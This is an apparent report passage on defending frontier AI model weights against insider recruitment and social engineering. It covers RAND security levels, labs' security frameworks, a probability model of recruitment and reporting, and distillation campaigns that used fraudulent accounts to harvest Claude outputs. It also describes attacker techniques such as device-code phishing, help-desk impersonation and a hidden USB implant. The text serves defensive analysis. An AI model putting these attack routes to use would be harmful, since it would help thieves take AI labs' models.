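### Controls that don't depend on the employee

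RAND's 2024 study recommends most of the measures in the table. The main exceptions are call-backs and identity checks before account resets, which banks and other companies already use against impersonators.

| Measure | Routes it hinders | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping fewer copies of the weights | All four | No private copies for experiments; waiting for shared machines |
| Letting fewer people reach them | All four | Asking a colleague or using a restricted tool |
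| Least privilege, with access that expires | All four, but least when the recruited person's job requires the access | Renewing permissions |
| Two-person authorization | All four, unless the attacker controls or fools both people | Waiting for a colleague |
| Phishing-resistant login keys | Taking over a login | A few seconds at each login |
| Limits on outgoing data | All four | Less freedom to inspect the weights and export results |
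| Identity checks at hiring | Being hired under a false identity | A visit in person for new staff |
| Identity checks before account resets | Taking over a login | Longer lockouts |
| Calling back on a known channel | Tricking an employee into one harmful action; fake help-desk calls | A few minutes, and some awkwardness with senior colleagues |

Each extra copy of the weights gives an attacker another set of administrators to deceive. RAND's standards keep weights on servers and off laptops from SL2 upward. At SL3, they allow weights in only a few centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that weights were still sometimes on researchers' laptops as late as May 2025. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American labs to be able to reach SL5.

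Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current work needs. RAND offers three ways to let researchers work with weights they can't copy. The first is to give them a small set of approved functions, such as sending in text and getting text back. The security team has to check these functions carefully, because someone could copy the whole file by repeatedly calling a function that reads one number at a time. The second is to let researchers run any code on a machine that sends out very little data. The third is an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. RAND warns that much popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, meets none of these conditions because it gives the user full access to the weights.

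How well the data limit works depends on how much data it allows out. In one of RAND's examples, the total leaving the machine in a year is less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. In another, up to 50 accounts for approved researchers may each take out a gigabyte a month. At that rate, one recruited researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model.

But a thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy can still perform well. RAND advises labs to treat the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need about eight years to take them, and an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The 50 allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the full file, so a lab that wanted to keep the total under 1 percent would have to set far smaller allowances. RAND's experts argued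 heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate research.

Two-person authorization requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive action, so an attacker who has fooled one engineer must also fool or recruit another. At SL3, RAND would apply this rule to changes in sensitive code and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve every new full copy of the weights. The rule fails if an engineer can force a change through without review, or if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit. An attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could also propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 therefore adds a wait of about a day, during which others can see and block the change.

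Hardware login keys mainly protect against fake login pages, and they do so effectively. An attacker can persuade an employee to type a password and a texted code into a fake page, and RAND cites a report of a criminal service that gets past such codes for $400 a month. A hardware key is a small device that responds only to the genuine website, so a fake page can't collect what an attacker needs to log in. RAND calls for these keys from SL2 upward and recommends that employees use them again for each action involving the weights, or after about a minute's pause.

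Security keys alone would not have stopped GTG-20006's device code phishing, because the victims approved a genuine sign-in. A company also has to restrict device code sign-ins.

A key also offers little protection if the help desk will register a new one for anyone who phones and claims to have lost theirs. Checking the caller's face on video is a weak safeguard now that live face-swapping is easy to obtain. The help desk could instead ask the employee to come in, or have a manager who knows them confirm the request. At SL5, RAND allows no resets for keys that protect the weights, so if someone loses such a key, the data it protects are lost as well.

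An employee who receives an urgent request can also hang up and call the supposed sender on a number from the company directory. This works however good the imitation is, as long as the attacker doesn't also control that phone line. The employee has to call before acting on the request. The Arup worker checked with head office only after sending the money. A call-back rule should also cover requests from executives. The rule does little against a recruiter who poses as an outside consultant, because the company directory has no number for that person.

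At SL3, RAND recommends that a lab give third-party services no access to the weights and require any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to match the lab's own security. Without the supplier requirement, a lab could meet every new employee in person while a contractor filled a post with someone nobody had met.

### What RAND asks for at SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND meant its security levels as a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures is likely to give, not as a formal standard. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the requirements most relevant to attacks that deceive or recruit an employee.

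| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | At most 100 people running code with limited output, 50 working on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies | No phones or other unapproved devices near the weights; no one or two people can physically reach them without further approval | Nobody, however trusted, works with the system alone |
| Personnel | Background checks for all staff; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | A program like the one for nuclear weapons staff for people with direct access; occasional integrity tests | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for executives and people handling sensitive material |
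| Outgoing data | Limits on some kinds of research access | Hardware limits on every connection, for example 5 percent of the weights' size a year in total | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network |
| Independent layers of defense | Two | Four | Eight |

An independent layer is a defense that should still hold if all the others fail. For example, two-person authorization and a data limit could count as two layers only if someone who got around the approvals couldn't also lift the limit. Counting layers this way suits the problem of deception, because a lab can assume that an attacker will fool somebody and check which defenses would remain.

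Up to 170 people could have some form of special access at SL3 if the three groups in the table didn't overlap. That is well above the low tens that some of RAND's experts insisted on, though only 20 of the 170 could make copies. Access would expire unless renewed.

SL3 is the first level designed to withstand insiders, and it relies heavily on colleagues to report warning signs. RAND would train employees to recognize when someone is approaching them, and preferably have the security team stage approaches to test whether employees report them. It cites a Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. A reporting program could therefore receive warnings in some cases, but in most of those studied it might have received none.

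The security team also grows, from at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, at SL3 to about 100 people at SL4. At SL3, outside testers receive real employee credentials so they can act as a malicious insider would. At SL4, a team starts from inside the protected system and tries to get information out.

SL4 lets security officers veto decisions about products, networks and the working environment, even commercially important ones. The lab also vets its investors, in case one uses their influence to weaken security. Employees learn how to report suspected wrongdoing outside the company, for example to the FBI if it involves a senior executive. Otherwise, an attacker who has compromised an executive, or can imitate one convincingly, may be able to override everyone else. RAND is less confident in the integrity tests. It is unclear how well they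 predict misconduct, although at least some kinds seem to deter it.

The physical protection at SL5 is meant to make key employees harder to threaten or extort. Constant supervision addresses employees who have already agreed to help an attacker and need to act unobserved.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 was enough against any attacker to the belief that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

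Thiergart thinks some government methods would not work at AI labs at all. American security clearances take too long, a very high share of technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would slow research too much. Few engineers want to move to the desert to live beside a data center. Thiergart therefore favors adapting government practice where possible and inventing new kinds of vetting where it isn't.

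Protecting algorithmic insights would restrict researchers even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection to involve government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

### Which attackers the labs' frameworks cover

Several labs publish safety frameworks, which match precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic's framework has been unusually specific about which insiders the company's security was not meant to stop.

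Anthropic amended its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that cross certain danger thresholds, in May 2025, according to the record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Under the policy at that time, the company tested the standard by asking whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers". The standard therefore did not cover a researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service, even if the recruiter had used nothing more advanced than a fake consultancy.

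A lab can have defenses against an attacker that its security standard excludes. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls, many of which it said were already in place. Employees would need a stated reason, a hardware key and approval to access weights, and their access would be temporary. Researchers would have tools that worked without direct access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and have outside testers simulate an insider attack. The list closely resembles RAND's SL3, but it has no figure for how many people could access the weights.

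Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around published safety goals and regular risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's reasons, reports that Anthropic thought it might be impossible to meet its higher security tiers on its own. The company cited RAND's conclusion that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community.

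OpenAI describes its security mainly by the controls it uses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased model weights, and also mentions independent assessments and controls on personnel risks. These measures are sensible, but their strength depends on how OpenAI implements them. "Multi-party approval" could mean that two people examine each request to copy the weights, or that a manager and an administrator approve a whole team's access once a year.

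OpenAI (2026) published this governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The company still uses its *Preparedness Framework* for the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, so the governance framework should be read as a minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters in November that the company's security program protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. That covers more kinds of attackers than Anthropic's old standard did, but no level of protection is stated, so it is hard to know what would count as failure.

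Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels more directly. It recommends slightly more than SL2 for highly manipulative models, but this doesn't show what security its current models have.

These statements don't support a ranking of the companies. Anthropic's exclusions are more useful for assessing the risk than OpenAI's broader claim, even if they look like an admission of weakness, because they identify attackers against whom Anthropic did not promise that level of protection.

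### Accounts from inside the labs

Outside observers have repeatedly judged the labs' security too weak for the threat. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy working for the US State Department, reported that technical staff at some labs privately considered security at many frontier labs inadequate against a sustained campaign by a sophisticated thief. That finding is more than two years old and predates most of the changes described below.

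In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, though a few very advanced ones might have been starting on SL4 and others were at a much lower level. Thiergart based the estimate on personal dealings with the companies, and no lab had published its level. If the estimate was right, most labs were only beginning to build the defenses that RAND designed with insiders in mind. The estimate is now eighteen months old and may no longer be accurate for any particular lab.

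Reports from November 2026 suggest the companies have since invested more in protection against spies. Constantin summarizes a Financial Times investigation that relied on people familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates meeting rooms for visitors from private ones. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

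Closed areas make it harder to overhear a conversation, photograph a screen or hide a recorder, as Alfozan allegedly did at OpenAI. They offer less protection for an engineer who gets a message at home, or for weights in a distant data center. Former intelligence officers should know how recruiters work, which may help them write better warnings and investigate reports. Hiring them shows that a company takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that employees have become harder to deceive.

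*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

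An attacker with one ordinary engineer's login could also search such a repository for the names of projects, systems and colleagues to use in a pretext.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The criticism and the reply can both be true, because a lab can guard its weights well while giving too many people access to its know-how.

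In August, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto improving its security infrastructure. Such a large reassignment during a close race with competitors suggests that much remained to be done. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". DePue was describing the industry's incentives and may not know what has changed at OpenAI since leaving.

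### What the public can't check

No frontier lab is known to have published the results of tests of its staff's defenses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many employees report a simulated attempt to manipulate them, how often a help desk resets an account for an impostor, or how quickly the security team notices someone copying weights. A lab that meets RAND's SL3 should already have run tests of this kind, since SL3 calls for simulated insider attacks.

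Security certifications are only partial evidence that a lab can resist social engineering. OpenAI cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls operated as described over a period of time. Such an audit can confirm that managers reviewed access permissions every quarter, but it isn't designed to test whether a patient recruiter could persuade one of them to approve an improper request.

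Labs have good reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of what their monitoring misses would help an attacker. That reason is weaker for the number of people with access to the weights, or the share of simulated social engineering attempts that staff reported over a year. A lab unwilling to publish even these figures could show them to an auditor, who could publish a judgment without the details.

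### Pressure from lawmakers and the White House

In April 2026, US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether each believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, how it vetted and monitored people with privileged access, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They requested answers by May 26. Banks's office published the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

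The senators' most useful question was how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to the weights, and how that number had changed. The answer could be compared with RAND's limits, although "indirect" access might cover many more people than RAND counted. The senators also asked how many Chinese citizens each company employed and which jobs were closed to them. Those answers would be much less useful for judging security, because nationality is a poor predictor of spying.

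Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. This makes the published promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to word them loosely. Companies may redact details from the published version to protect their security or trade secrets.

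The law's incident-reporting rule would not cover the most likely kind of theft. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government quietly copied a model and used it for research, the developer might therefore not have to report it under that provision.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about people. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. It also calls for training in recognizing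 and reporting insider threats. Including contractors closes a gap that attackers could easily exploit, but background checks and training are the measures with the weakest evidence of stopping someone a spy recruits after they are hired.

The White House has set the nearest deadlines. On December 3, 2026, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are due to hire their auditors. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed in September. How much the audits improve weight security will largely depend on whether auditors may test employees with staged approaches and fake calls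 to the help desk, or may only review the written rules.

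## How numbers, access rules and reporting change the risk

If auditors stage fake approaches at the labs, their most useful results will be the share of employees who comply and the share who report the approach to the security team. Until those figures exist, defenders can use a simple model with invented values to see how the number of people with access, the approval rules and reporting together affect the risk.

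### An illustrative model

Suppose an attacker approaches *n* people who have access to the weights, and each has the same probability *p* of yielding, either by agreeing to help or by being deceived. If they react independently, the chance that all of them hold out is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one yields is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance of success with any one person, is 0.5 percent, an attacker who approaches 40 people has an 18 percent chance of at least one success. Approaching 400 people raises that chance to 87 percent.

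If the lab requires two people to approve a copy of the weights, the attacker needs at least two successes. The chance of exactly one is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), and subtracting it from the earlier result leaves the chance of two or more. The table includes 20 and 170 people because RAND's SL3 allows 20 people to make copies and up to 170 to have some form of special access. The table's last column assumes that 5 percent of the people approached tell the security team.

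| People approached | At least one yields | At least two yield | At least one reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% | 64% |
| 40 | 18% | 1.7% | 87% |
| 170 | 57% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 87% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Limiting access and requiring two approvals reinforce each other. While the risks are small, halving the number of people with access roughly halves the chance that at least one yields, but cuts the chance that at least two yield to about a quarter. With 400 people, the attacker has better than even odds despite the two-person rule.

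The two-person figures apply only if the attacker has to compromise both people. If colleagues approve half of all requests without reviewing them, one compromised engineer is enough half the time, and the risk for 40 people rises from 1.7 percent to about 10 percent.

A lab can also cut the number of people with access to the weights too far. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that a nuclear site with few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule. A lab with five authorized engineers would have the same problem during an overnight outage, and might start granting exceptions to the rule.

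### What one report can do

AI can make each message almost free, but every message still gives one more employee a chance to report it. If 5 percent of employees report the messages they receive, the first report comes after about 20 approaches on average. An attacker who writes to everyone has the best chance of finding someone who yields, but will almost certainly alert the lab.

How much the alert helps depends on what the lab does next. Suppose the attacker approaches people one after another, and the lab shuts down the whole campaign at the first report. The attacker then succeeds only if somebody yields before anybody reports. Because reporting is ten times as common as yielding in this example, that happens at most one time in 11, or 9 percent, however many people the attacker approaches. The risk falls from 18 to 8 percent for 40 people and from 87 to 9 percent for 400, but it doesn't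 fall at all if nobody reads the report.

In practice, approaches to different employees overlap, so the timing of reports matters. An attacker stealing logins can message everyone at once and use the first stolen session before the security team has opened the first report. Recruitment takes weeks or months, so a report on the first day could protect colleagues who are still writing harmless essays for the same fake consultancy, provided somebody warns them.

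One strange message proves little, so a lab has to look for others like it. Anthropic described a similar problem with distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A single prompt could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed a campaign. Many recruitment messages will have gone to employees' personal accounts, which the lab can't search, so it can see a pattern only if staff report the messages to one place.

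Blocking the sender isn't enough. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, and an attacker can replace a persona just as easily. A warning should therefore give the name on the profile and also describe the request, such as an offer to pay for essays about the lab's computing clusters.

In the Tesla case, one employee's report led to an arrest within weeks. The fake consultancies whose websites the FBI seized in June 2026 had operated for more than two years, and it isn't public when recipients first reported their suspicions.

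The 5 percent reporting rate is a guess. In the survey where workers judged AI-written phishing emails, about a third of those who would not open the link said they would report the email, but a flattering job offer on LinkedIn may not seem worth reporting. If the rate were 1 percent, a campaign against 40 people would produce at least one report only 33 percent of the time.

### Where the assumptions fail

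The next table changes the assumptions behind the 40-person example.

| Situation | At least one yields | At least two yield | At least one reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18% | 1.7% | 87% |
| In one campaign in ten, everyone has a 5% chance of yielding; otherwise nobody yields | 9% | 6% | 87% |
| One person has a 20% chance of yielding and the other 39 have none | 20% | 0% | 87% |
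| The attacker identifies that one person and approaches nobody else | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| A patient attacker approaches five people, each with a 3% chance of yielding | 14% | 0.8% | 23% |

People at one lab share the same managers, news and grievances, so their reactions are correlated. A bitter dispute over a military contract could make many of them receptive at once, and one convincing fake executive could fool a whole team. In the second row, the average chance of yielding is still 0.5 percent, but it is concentrated in bad moments. This halves the chance of a single success but more than triples the chance of a double success. A lab that relies on two-person approval should therefore worry most about whatever could sway or deceive both people together. Drawing the two approvers from different teams would help.

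Some people are also more susceptible than others. These differences hardly change the chance of at least one success if the attacker writes to everyone. They matter much more if the attacker can tell who is susceptible, because the attacker can then approach only that person and give the other 39 nothing to report. For this reason, AI that assesses people well could be more dangerous than AI that writes to more of them.

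Reporting works best against the cheap mass approaches that AI makes possible. It offers much less protection against patient recruiters who use the careful approaches that intelligence services used before AI. Approaching five carefully chosen people creates almost the same risk as approaching 40 at random, with only a 23 percent chance of a report. Even stopping that campaign at the first report would lower the attacker's chance of success only from 14 to 13 percent.

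Sharing warnings should make everyone who hears them less likely to yield. But in a large group, people may assume that someone else has already spoken up. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a related worry in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argues that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. In one of Sagan's examples, each extra guard brought a 15 percent penalty because the others tried less hard, and a force of six guards was useless. Bunn multiplied the penalties instead of subtracting them, and the force no longer became useless. With a 5 percent penalty, it became almost fully effective.

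Neither scholar had data on the size of the effect. Bunn recommended measuring it in exercises with mock attackers, and a lab could measure its reporting rate the same way. The chance that an employee will yield is harder to measure, because accepting money for a staged essay does not show that they would copy the weights.

The model also covers only one campaign. If five attackers each ran a separate campaign against the same 40 people, the chance that at least one person yielded would be 63 percent.

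### The case that AI greatly raises the risk

People who expect AI to make theft through insiders much more common usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Skilled labor limited how many people an attacker could approach.
2. AI removes that limit.
3. If an attacker approaches enough people, some will yield.
4. A person who yields can deliver the weights.

Labor was probably a real limit for criminals and small states, but a much weaker one for a leading state that already had a list of names. The court cases suggest that labor was a limit, since handlers were shorter of time than of money. The best objection is that a state doesn't need to save labor when only 40 people matter. RAND's OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, more than two for each target. But an intelligence service may not know who the 40 are, and few of its officers may understand what they do. In *Espionage in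 Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former case officer, doubts that ordinary CIA case officers would recognize valuable talk about neural networks or chipmaking, and wants all of them to have basic training in AI.

**Does AI remove the limit?** *The Digital Case Officer* (SCSP, 2025), an American think tank's report on how US intelligence agencies could use AI, says AI can build rapport with hundreds of potential sources at once. However, it also says that winning the trust needed for betrayal is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". *The Honey Trap and the Hard Drive* (Paul, 2026) likewise calls recruitment "stubbornly human", but its main example is a contested affair at Nvidia in which nobody has shown that any secret was passed on.

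AI may be able to win people's trust, since volunteers in the experiments trusted an AI more than a human partner after a week of messages. Mulligan also thinks AI already rivals people at persuasion in limited settings. AI could also do only part of the job. In SCSP's fictional example, an AI system finds a discontented researcher and chats with them for about a week before a human officer takes over and arranges a meeting. An attacker working this way still needs skilled officers, but only for people who have already shown interest. Officers' time remains a limit, though a looser one, because each officer can attend only so many meetings.

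In the model, if each person has any fixed chance above zero of yielding, an attacker who approaches enough people is nearly certain to succeed. Mulligan gives a reason to expect some people in this field to be receptive. Many potential sources feel conflicted about their AI work, and some fear that AI threatens humanity's survival. Mulligan suggests telling such people that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. A foreign service could make the same claim about itself, or pose as a safety group.

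The objection is that the chance of yielding isn't fixed and that the number of people is limited. Mulligan argues that it may be rational to trust electronic messages less as AI gets better at persuasion, because a listener can't be sure whether a convincing message is true or just skillful. People who reasoned this way would be harder to recruit. The people the fake consultancies recruited were less careful, but their willingness to sell reports doesn't show that they would have stolen something as closely guarded as model weights. In an interview for Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan says that people in national security organizations are mostly trustworthy and loyal. If only one lab employee in 2,000 would yield, an attacker who approached 40 would have about a 2 percent chance of finding one who would. It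 is safe to assume that somebody among thousands of employees will yield, but much less safe to assume this of the few dozen who can copy the weights.

RAND's stronger controls, if a lab fully adopted them, would make it harder for one recruited employee to deliver the weights, because that employee would still need a second person's approval and face a limit on outgoing data. But outsiders can't confirm how well any lab applies such controls, and a recruit can help without copying the file. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about RAND's 2024 study, describes a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. An employee who plugged one in could give hackers the access they lacked. SCSP notes that an insider may be the only way into a network with no connection to the internet. As labs isolate their weights, attackers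 may therefore have more reason to recruit employees.

How much AI raises the risk therefore depends heavily on the lab. Suppose AI lets an attacker approach 40 people instead of five, with the original 0.5 percent chance of success each time. The chance of at least one success rises from 2.5 to 18 percent, about sevenfold. At a lab that stopped each campaign at the first report, it would rise from 2.2 to 8 percent, less than fourfold. Both calculations cover only the chance that an employee yields, and don't account for the controls on copying the weights.

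### Would an attacker choose an easier route?

Even if the argument holds, an attacker may never need to recruit anyone. They could hack the lab, hire its staff or use distillation.

Hacking is the closest substitute for social engineering because it can also get an attacker the model weights. Nevo described machine-learning software as "shockingly insecure" and gave the SolarWinds attack as an example of what skilled hackers can do. Attackers, probably Russian, hid a backdoor in software updates that about 18,000 organizations installed, then chose more than 200 of them to attack. They had access for about 14 months. The interview is old, and AI has since made software flaws easier both to find and to fix. Attackers can also combine hacking with social engineering, so having one method available doesn't make the other harmless.

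A company can gain know-how without stealing files by hiring a lab's researchers, but it won't get a finished model that way. Such hiring is also difficult for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions also tend to stay.

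Distillation has the best public evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, a speed that a human recruiter could hardly match.

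By September, three American security agencies had said in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of AI development at six named Chinese companies, and that it had made development significantly faster and cheaper (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official went further, calling distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work disagreed, pointing to advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

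Some AI researchers are also skeptical. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. It estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But it warned that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) doubts that Chinese labs would suffer badly if they lost access altogether.

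Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter post *How distillation is used today* that distillation is becoming less useful. Training on another model's answers helps mainly at an early stage. Later, developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Lambert therefore thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the security agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of Fable 5 data.

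Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. More recent reporting suggests that at least one company depended on distillation. Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5 partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to one of the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI still released a smaller model that month.

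Distillation has been a safer choice than espionage for a company that wants to compete. The company's engineers can work from home, nobody has to betray an employer, and a blocked account costs little to replace. This may be one reason the public record contains many distillation campaigns but no known case of a recruited employee handing over frontier weights.

But distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and nobody can distill a model that its developer keeps entirely private. A copy of the weights includes everything the model gained from reinforcement learning. If Lambert is right that this stage is increasingly important, stolen weights are gaining value relative to copied answers.

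The crackdown on distillation could also push some companies toward theft. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Stolen weights would let a company skip the computation needed for training, although serving millions of customers would still take many chips. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has responded to the restrictions by trying to recruit lab staff.

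How much a company would gain from theft depends on how far behind it is. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, which suggests a head start of months. Nevo thought theft might give an attacker years of advantage, but was more worried about someone using a stolen model to do serious harm. The stolen model would remain just as dangerous after a newer one appeared elsewhere. Someone who only wants a model without monitoring can download an openly released one. The attackers with the strongest reason to recruit an insider are therefore those who need an ability that only the guarded models have.
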